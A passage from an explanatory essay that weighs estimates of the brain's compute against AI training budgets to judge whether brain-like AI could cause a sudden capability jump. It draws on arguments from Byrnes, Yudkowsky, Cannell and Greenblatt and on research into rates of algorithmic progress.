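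Even after that huge reduction, 1,100 tireless researchers in one building could still be a large and sudden change, so at this brain estimate Cannell's objection shrinks the overhang but doesn't remove it. In 2023 anyone could rent eight A100s, an earlier Nvidia data-centre chip, for less than $10 an hour. Byrnes thought that scientists of von Neumann's ability at that price would transform the world, even if he had underestimated the compute required by a factor of ten.

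A poor fit between the algorithm and the chips matters more if the brain estimate is high. At 10^17 FLOP/s, the top of Carlsmith's main range, Colossus 2 has enough peak compute to run 15,000 brains. With a thousandfold penalty like the one Cannell described, it could run 15. A developer could then show that the new algorithm worked but could not deploy it widely on available chips.

The algorithm might still be very efficient on the right hardware. Neuromorphic chips imitate the brain by keeping memory and calculation in the same place, which avoids most of the fetching of data from memory. Peake's *AI Chip Architectures* lists them among the designs in serious development, but not among those in real deployment, which mostly do matrix multiplication. If the brain's algorithm needed neuromorphic chips, almost none would be available when it was discovered, and capability would rise only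 as fast as factories could make more.

Ordinary improvements to graphics chips would only slowly reduce the mismatch between memory bandwidth and computing power. Epoch AI estimates that the world's total memory bandwidth is growing 4.1-fold a year and its computing power 3.4-fold, so the ratio between them improves by about 20% a year. At that rate, closing the 300-fold difference between 15 million systems and 48,000 would take about 30 years. A programmer could close it without new chips by finding a way to reuse each number 300 times, and Byrnes expects researchers to have many such options.

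## Which estimates does the sudden-jump argument depend on?

The argument that a small team could cause a sudden jump depends on a brain compute estimate of about 10^13 FLOP/s, near the bottom of the published range. The argument that only the largest AI companies could cause one depends on an estimate below roughly 5×10^17 FLOP/s. Some arguments about an overhang don't depend on the estimate. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks a program could be far more efficient than the brain, while Jacob Cannell thinks the brain is already close to the practical limit. Even a very large efficiency gap might take years to close.

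### What each version needs

Byrnes expects a small group to cause the jump. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he guesses that the training run would take a thousandth of GPT-4's training compute, which comes to 2×10^22 FLOP, or 2×10^13 FLOP/s over a human lifetime of learning. He thinks tens of thousands of groups worldwide could afford such a run, so knowing where all the giant data centres are would help governments only slightly.

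He also guesses that one gaming card could do the training, though it might take many months. An RTX 4090 peaks at about 8×10^13 FLOP/s with 32-bit numbers. In six months at that speed, it could perform:

8×10^13 FLOP/s × 1.6×10^7 seconds ≈ 1.3×10^21 FLOP

Over 10^9 seconds, that is about 10^12 FLOP/s, below the range of 10^13 to 10^25. Counting only 15 years of waking hours raises the figure to 4×10^12, still below the range. With 8-bit numbers, the card's peak is about eight times higher, so six months at that speed would give about 10^22 FLOP. Over 10^9 seconds, that is 10^13 FLOP/s, the bottom of the range.

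Byrnes assumes that a machine could learn at least 100 times faster than a person. Part of this speed-up comes from faster processing and from gathering many experiences in parallel, which shorten training without reducing the number of operations. The rest comes from avoiding human inefficiencies, such as time spent on things an AGI developer doesn't care about. Only this second part would reduce the compute needed for a lifetime of learning, and Byrnes doesn't estimate it separately.

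In practice, he expects researchers to use something like ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. At 40% of their top 8-bit speed, ten H100s would perform about 10^22 FLOP in that time, which is as much as a brain running at 10^13 FLOP/s would perform in a lifetime. The table compares this with other budgets, assuming each H100 rents for $2 an hour.

| Who could cause the jump | Training compute (FLOP) | Highest brain estimate that fits (FLOP/s) | Rental cost |
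|---|---|---|---|
| A hobbyist with one gaming card for six months, using 32-bit numbers | 10^21 | 10^12 | Under $1,000 |
| A small team with ten H100s for two weeks | 10^22 | 10^13 | $7,000 |
| A team with a thousandth of GPT-4's compute | 2×10^22 | 2×10^13 | $14,000 |
| A start-up with $1 million | 1.4×10^24 | 1.4×10^15 | $1 million |
| A company matching Grok 4's run | 5×10^26 | 5×10^17 | $350 million |

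At Carlsmith's best guess of 10^15 FLOP/s, a lifetime of learning would cost about $700,000. That is too much for most hobbyists but affordable for many companies and universities.

If the brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s, Byrnes's budget of 2×10^22 FLOP could still be enough, but only with an algorithm 50 times as efficient as the brain's.

If the brain runs at about 5×10^17 FLOP/s (Grok 4's break-even rate) or more, it no longer supports the large-company version of the argument. Even at 10^17 FLOP/s, a company that matched the brain's efficiency would need a fifth of the compute Grok 4 used, assuming that Grok 4 and a person are equally capable.

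### Could an algorithm be better than the brain's?

Yudkowsky argued in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines* (2021) that someone who really understood intelligence could match a human mind with fewer FLOP/s than the brain puts to good use. If he is right, there could be an overhang even if high estimates of the brain's compute are correct. At 10^18 FLOP/s, for example, a lifetime of learning takes 10^27 FLOP, twice Grok 4's training compute. An algorithm 100 times as efficient as the brain's would need 10^25 FLOP, a fiftieth of Grok 4's.

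Yudkowsky's main reason is that neurons are slow. A typical neuron can fire at most about 200 times a second, so neuroscientists have a rule of thumb that any mental task done at the speed of perception takes no more than 100 sequential steps. The brain compensates by doing a huge number of operations in parallel. A computer that can perform 1,000 operations one after another can always do the work of 1,000 simultaneous operations, but the reverse isn't generally true, because some steps need the results of earlier ones. Yudkowsky compares the brain to a word processor running on a machine limited to 100 cycles a second. The machine might need a billion processors to respond in time, although word processing doesn't inherently require that much computation.

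This makes it likely that some of the brain's work could take fewer operations on a computer, but it doesn't show how much, or whether that includes learning. Cannell also objects, in *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* (2023), that modern chips get their speed from parallel work too. A processor that does one operation at a time manages a few billion per second, while a graphics chip manages about 10^15. Even if Yudkowsky is right that a strictly sequential method needs fewer operations, it would have to need several hundred thousand times fewer to run as fast as a parallel one on existing chips.

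Yudkowsky's other reason is that evolution has had little time to refine general intelligence. He contrasts the brain with ATP synthase, a protein that makes the cell's fuel. ATP synthase is more than 1.5 billion years old and may be nearly 100% energy-efficient. He estimates that the brain's computation is about half a million times less efficient than the thermodynamic limit. He concludes that the brain's software isn't even 1% as efficient as it could be.

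The factor of half a million measures energy per operation, so it supports only a general expectation that evolution leaves room for improvement. The 1% figure for software is Yudkowsky's judgement.

He also denied that an estimate of the brain's compute could predict when AGI will arrive. In his view, the compute needed depends on how much people know about building minds, and "we know almost nothing" about how it falls as knowledge grows. This also limits the overhang argument, because although an algorithm more efficient than the brain's may well exist, nobody has an example from which to measure how much compute it would save.

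### Cannell's case that little room remains

Cannell's *Brain Efficiency* argues that the brain is close to the practical limits for a learning machine with its size and power supply. He reasons that if the brain were a million times less efficient than the limit, hardware could improve a millionfold after AI matched the brain, and an intelligence explosion might produce that improvement quickly. If the brain is near the limit, most of the possible improvement will already have happened by the time AI matches it.

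Several physicists and engineers disputed Cannell's energy calculations. The organiser of a 2023 contest to check them wrote in *Brain Efficiency Cannell Prize Contest Award Ceremony* that he had gone from "very sympathetic" to "much more skeptical". One winner gave the example of a 100-metre coaxial cable, which loses about 0.05 femtojoules per bit per millimetre. Cannell had put the theoretical minimum for ordinary wires at about 10, which is 200 times as much. The physicist Jess Riedel had earlier said, in Open Philanthropy's *Discussions with Dr. Jess Riedel, Spring 2020*, that the brain's computation was very unlikely to be anywhere near Landauer's limit.

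This dispute matters less to the overhang argument than either side's rhetoric suggests. A machine with the brain's abilities could use 20 kilowatts, 1,000 times the brain's power, and its electricity would cost about $2 an hour at ten cents per kilowatt-hour. *Brain Efficiency* also explicitly leaves out the efficiency of the brain's software, meaning the methods people learn for tasks such as physics or programming.

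Cannell argues that the underlying learning algorithm is efficient. People can recognise what is in a picture within 100 milliseconds to a second, which allows only a dozen to a hundred steps between brain areas. He takes this as a sign that the brain has learned to use close to the minimum number of steps. Artificial networks trained on natural images also develop edge detectors like those in the first visual area of the cortex. In Cannell's view, evolution reached similar designs in several distant lineages, and AI researchers then rediscovered them. He therefore thinks a radically better design is unlikely.

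However, the number of sequential steps measures speed, and a circuit with few steps can still have far more parts than it needs. The similarity between brains and artificial networks is also weaker evidence than it looks, because researchers took the idea of neural networks from the brain. Evolution and the usual training methods both make small improvements to what already exists, so both could miss a better design that is far from any of their starting points.

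One of Cannell's comparisons rests on an arithmetic error. He wrote that DeepMind's AlphaZero matched human champions at Go after about 40,000 games, the number he estimated for a professional's career. He based the AlphaZero figure on 100,000 updates of 4,000 positions each, which he multiplied to get 4 million positions. The correct product is 400 million, or 4 million games at his rate of 100 positions a game. On these figures, professionals learned Go from about a hundredth as many games as AlphaZero.

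The overhang argument could hold even if the brain's algorithm were perfect, because deep learning could still be hundreds of times less efficient than the brain. To rule out a large overhang, Cannell also needs his claim that deep learning has already found roughly the brain's method.

His own figures leave some room for doubt. In *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* (2023), he estimated that a brain uses 10^23 to 10^25 FLOP in 30 years. In *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, he put the equivalent on graphics chips at 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP. Grok 4 used 5 to 500 times that amount. In a footnote to the second post, he said he had found potential for "perhaps a few OOM [orders of magnitude] improvement here or there", but thought that AI would need much of it just to reach powerful AGI.

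Cannell thought a sudden jump was possible, and more plausible if matching the brain took compute near the low end of his estimates or if a developer could get far more chips. In 2023 he assumed that the whole world had fewer than a million high-end graphics chips, which could together perform about 10^26 FLOP a day. Colossus 2 alone can now perform more than that. He also assumed that each further step in capability takes ten times as much compute as the last. If human-level AI took 10^26 FLOP, all the chips he counted in 2023 would have needed more than a week to complete the next step. Colossus 2 could complete it in about eight days at peak speed.

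### Would weaker versions come first?

A large efficiency gap causes a sudden jump only if somebody closes most of it within weeks or months. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt argued that this is unlikely because people will have weaker versions of the algorithm before the complete one, and can run them on much larger clusters or combine them with LLMs. He expects somebody to automate large parts of AI research this way more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

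He gives the example of an algorithm that needs 1,000 times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning to match top experts. Getting from there to the brain's efficiency would take a while, in his view, and would be the main limit on the speed of progress. Whether anyone could afford this early version depends on the brain estimate:

| Brain compute estimate (FLOP/s) | Compute for the early version (FLOP) | Comparison |
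|---|---|---|
| 10^13 | 10^25 | Half of GPT-4's training compute |
| 10^15 | 10^27 | Twice Grok 4's, or about ten days at Colossus 2 |
| 10^17 | 10^29 | Ten times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days |

Low estimates of brain compute therefore help Greenblatt's argument as well as Byrnes's. If a brain runs at 10^13 FLOP/s, a small team could eventually train an AGI, but a large company could train one much earlier with a very inefficient version of the algorithm. The company's first success might still surprise everyone, but it could take years of further improvement before an AGI could run on a gaming card.

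Greenblatt also doubts that a simple algorithm can be perfected quickly. He thinks a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern LLMs, yet developing them took many years of research. Chess and Go programs also took years to improve from the level of weak human players to that of the best.

He used AlphaGo Zero's training to estimate how much extra compute such progress takes. Ten times more compute raised the program's level by perhaps 2 to 4 standard deviations of human playing ability. He estimated that going from a skilled player to well beyond the world champion, a gain of about 5.5 standard deviations, takes 30 to 300 times more compute. For AIs that are matching top people, he expects each tenfold increase to add only about 1.2 standard deviations. At that rate, a gain of 5.5 standard deviations would take about 40,000 times more compute.

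Byrnes answers that a delay would require an obstacle that lets the new kind of AI do impressive things but keeps it from becoming superintelligent, even after hundreds of person-years of experiments. He can't think of one. Once researchers broadly understand how the brain learns, he expects them to find the remaining tricks in the roughly 100,000 papers neuroscientists have already written. He guesses that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence will take between zero and 30 person-years of research. AI 2027, a scenario in which LLMs lead to superintelligence, estimates millions of person-years.

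Byrnes argues that LLMs became useful early by imitating human writing, whereas a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself, as AlphaZero did when it learned Go without human games. He gives the example of deaf children in Nicaragua who grew up without a grammatical language and created one, which an LLM trained on no grammatical text would never do. He thinks a brain-like system would need nearly all the important parts of the algorithm before it could do anything that LLMs can't. Weaker versions would exist, but hardly anyone would notice them.

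Greenblatt replied that developers could add imitation to a brain-like system and train it on 10^26 FLOP's worth of the best human data, which would make it useful sooner, at a lower level of ability. Byrnes thinks imitation would hinder such a system, because someone who copied everything another person said in the same situations would have less reason to ask what that person meant.

Another commenter on the post pointed out that evolution builds things in small steps, each of which has to be useful. The brain's algorithm might therefore combine 20 or so separate innovations, and an AI with only some of them should already be fairly capable. A third participant disagreed because researchers may not find the parts in the order evolution did. Engineers developed the steam engine gradually from cruder machines, but someone who copied a modern one piece by piece might find that it didn't work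 until the last piece was in place.

The better LLMs become, the less likely anyone is to notice a half-finished rival algorithm, which supports Byrnes's prediction of little warning. But better LLMs also make the jump smaller, because the new system would overtake more capable AI. Byrnes compared LLMs to the Go programs that came before AlphaGo. Greenblatt replied that, by this analogy, LLMs would automate a substantial share of human work before the new algorithm arrived, which is quite different from a breakthrough in a basement.

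### How long would the gap take to close?

If algorithms became three times as efficient every year, the time needed to close an efficiency gap would be:

years = log(gap) ÷ log(3)

It would take about 1.5 years to close a gap of 5, 6 years to close a gap of 500, and 10 years to close a gap of 50,000. These gaps are Grok 4's compute ratios for brain estimates of 10^17, 10^15 and 10^13 FLOP/s, so the calculation assumes that Grok 4 and a person are equally capable. To close a gap of 500 in six months, algorithms would have to improve at a rate of 250,000-fold a year.

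The threefold rate comes largely from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024), which analysed more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023. It found that the compute needed to predict text equally well halved about every 8 months, with a 90% confidence interval of about 2 to 22 months. Across that interval, algorithmic progress would take between about 18 months and 16 years to close a 500-fold gap. The method also leaves out progress on tasks such as coding and mathematics, as one of the researchers told MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL.

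Other methods give much faster rates. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) found that between 2023 and 2025, the compute needed to match earlier models fell by a factor of 16 to 60 each year, including improvements made after the initial training on text. A commenter objected that the result depends mainly on Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers are widely believed to have used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient algorithms, so later models could easily be more efficient.

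The commenter put Grok 4 in the same group, which is a reason not to measure the gap between brains and deep learning by that model alone. For the Claude models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP, the compute ratio is below 100 if a brain runs at 10^15 FLOP/s. A gap of 100 would take about four years to close at the rate of threefold per year.

### Do past rates apply to a new algorithm?

Much of the measured progress may come from larger training runs. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an estimated 22,000-fold gain in efficiency from 2012 to 2023. They removed important innovations from small models, one at a time or together, and measured how much compute each had saved. Together, these innovations explained less than a factor of 10. They estimated from other published work that innovations they hadn't tested added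 less than another factor of 10. That leaves a factor of at least 220 unexplained.

Most of the rest came from innovations that save more compute in larger models, according to the team's summary, *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. The most important was replacing LSTMs, an older kind of network that reads text one word at a time, with the Transformer, the design behind today's LLMs. Another was the Chinchilla rule for balancing model size against data.

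In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), Byrnes explains how this can make progress look continuous. Suppose the Transformer's advantage over LSTMs is ten times greater at 2025 model sizes than at 2018 sizes. If developers had switched to Transformers in 2018 and then only built larger ones, the usual method would still have shown a tenfold algorithmic improvement over those years.

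Byrnes estimates that, apart from the Transformer and Chinchilla, better learning algorithms have saved less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. As a check, he considered nanochat, a small model that matches OpenAI's GPT-2 of 2019 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training it costs $73, compared with about $43,000 for GPT-2. He suggested that this 600-fold saving might break down as:

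6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (learning algorithms) × 2.5 (better use of chips) × 8 (better data) = 600

Byrnes chose these factors to show that his account was plausible, and didn't measure each of them. Commenters thought he had underestimated the gains from algorithms. One listed many innovations in recent Chinese models that Gundlach and colleagues hadn't tested, and credited one of them, a training method called Muon, with a factor of 2. Another doubted that experiments on small models could detect gains that appear in large ones. Byrnes had raised his estimate from 3–5 times to about 10 times after similar comments.

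The choice of rate makes a large difference to the closing times:

| Gap | At 1.3 times a year | At 3 times a year | At 16 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 years | 1.5 years | 7 months |
| 500 | 24 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 50,000 | 41 years | 10 years | 4 years |

If ordinary refinement improves deep learning's efficiency by 30% a year, as Byrnes estimates, a large gap between deep learning and the brain would remain for decades, and somebody could still close it suddenly with a new algorithm. If efficiency improves 16-fold a year, deep learning might match the brain before anyone discovers the brain's algorithm.

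None of these rates directly measures how quickly researchers would improve a new algorithm once they had a first version. Byrnes argues that they would improve it quickly. He reads the history of LLMs as showing that researchers soon get close to the best a given approach can do, and that most later gains come from more data and compute. He attributes a stronger form of this view to Paul Christiano. Christiano suggested in 2018 that 20 good graduate students from 1990 could plausibly have come close to the best AI of 2017 in three years if they had been given the hardware, data and software tools of 2017.

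The Transformer is a mixed precedent for a sudden jump. One design change brought a very large gain in efficiency, as Byrnes's scenario requires, but much of the gain appeared only as companies built larger models over several years. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, was trained in about 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 31 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1-405B. Epoch AI found that DeepSeek-V3's most effective innovations also work best at large scale. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats this dependence on scale as weak evidence against projecting past rates of progress forward, and concludes that it could support either side in the debate over whether AI could rapidly improve its own software.

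If the brain's algorithm also works best at scale, a small team might test it on toy models and see nothing remarkable. A company with enough chips to run it at full size could then see a large improvement all at once.

Byrnes expects brain-like AI to improve faster than LLMs did because each training run will need little compute, so researchers can try many ideas. This depends on a low estimate of the brain's compute. At 10^13 FLOP/s, a lifetime-length run costs about $7,000, and a team with $10 million could do 1,400 of them. At 10^15, the same money pays for 14 runs, and at 10^17, for a seventh of a run. Researchers would then have to rely on much smaller experiments, which might not show how the algorithm performs at full size.
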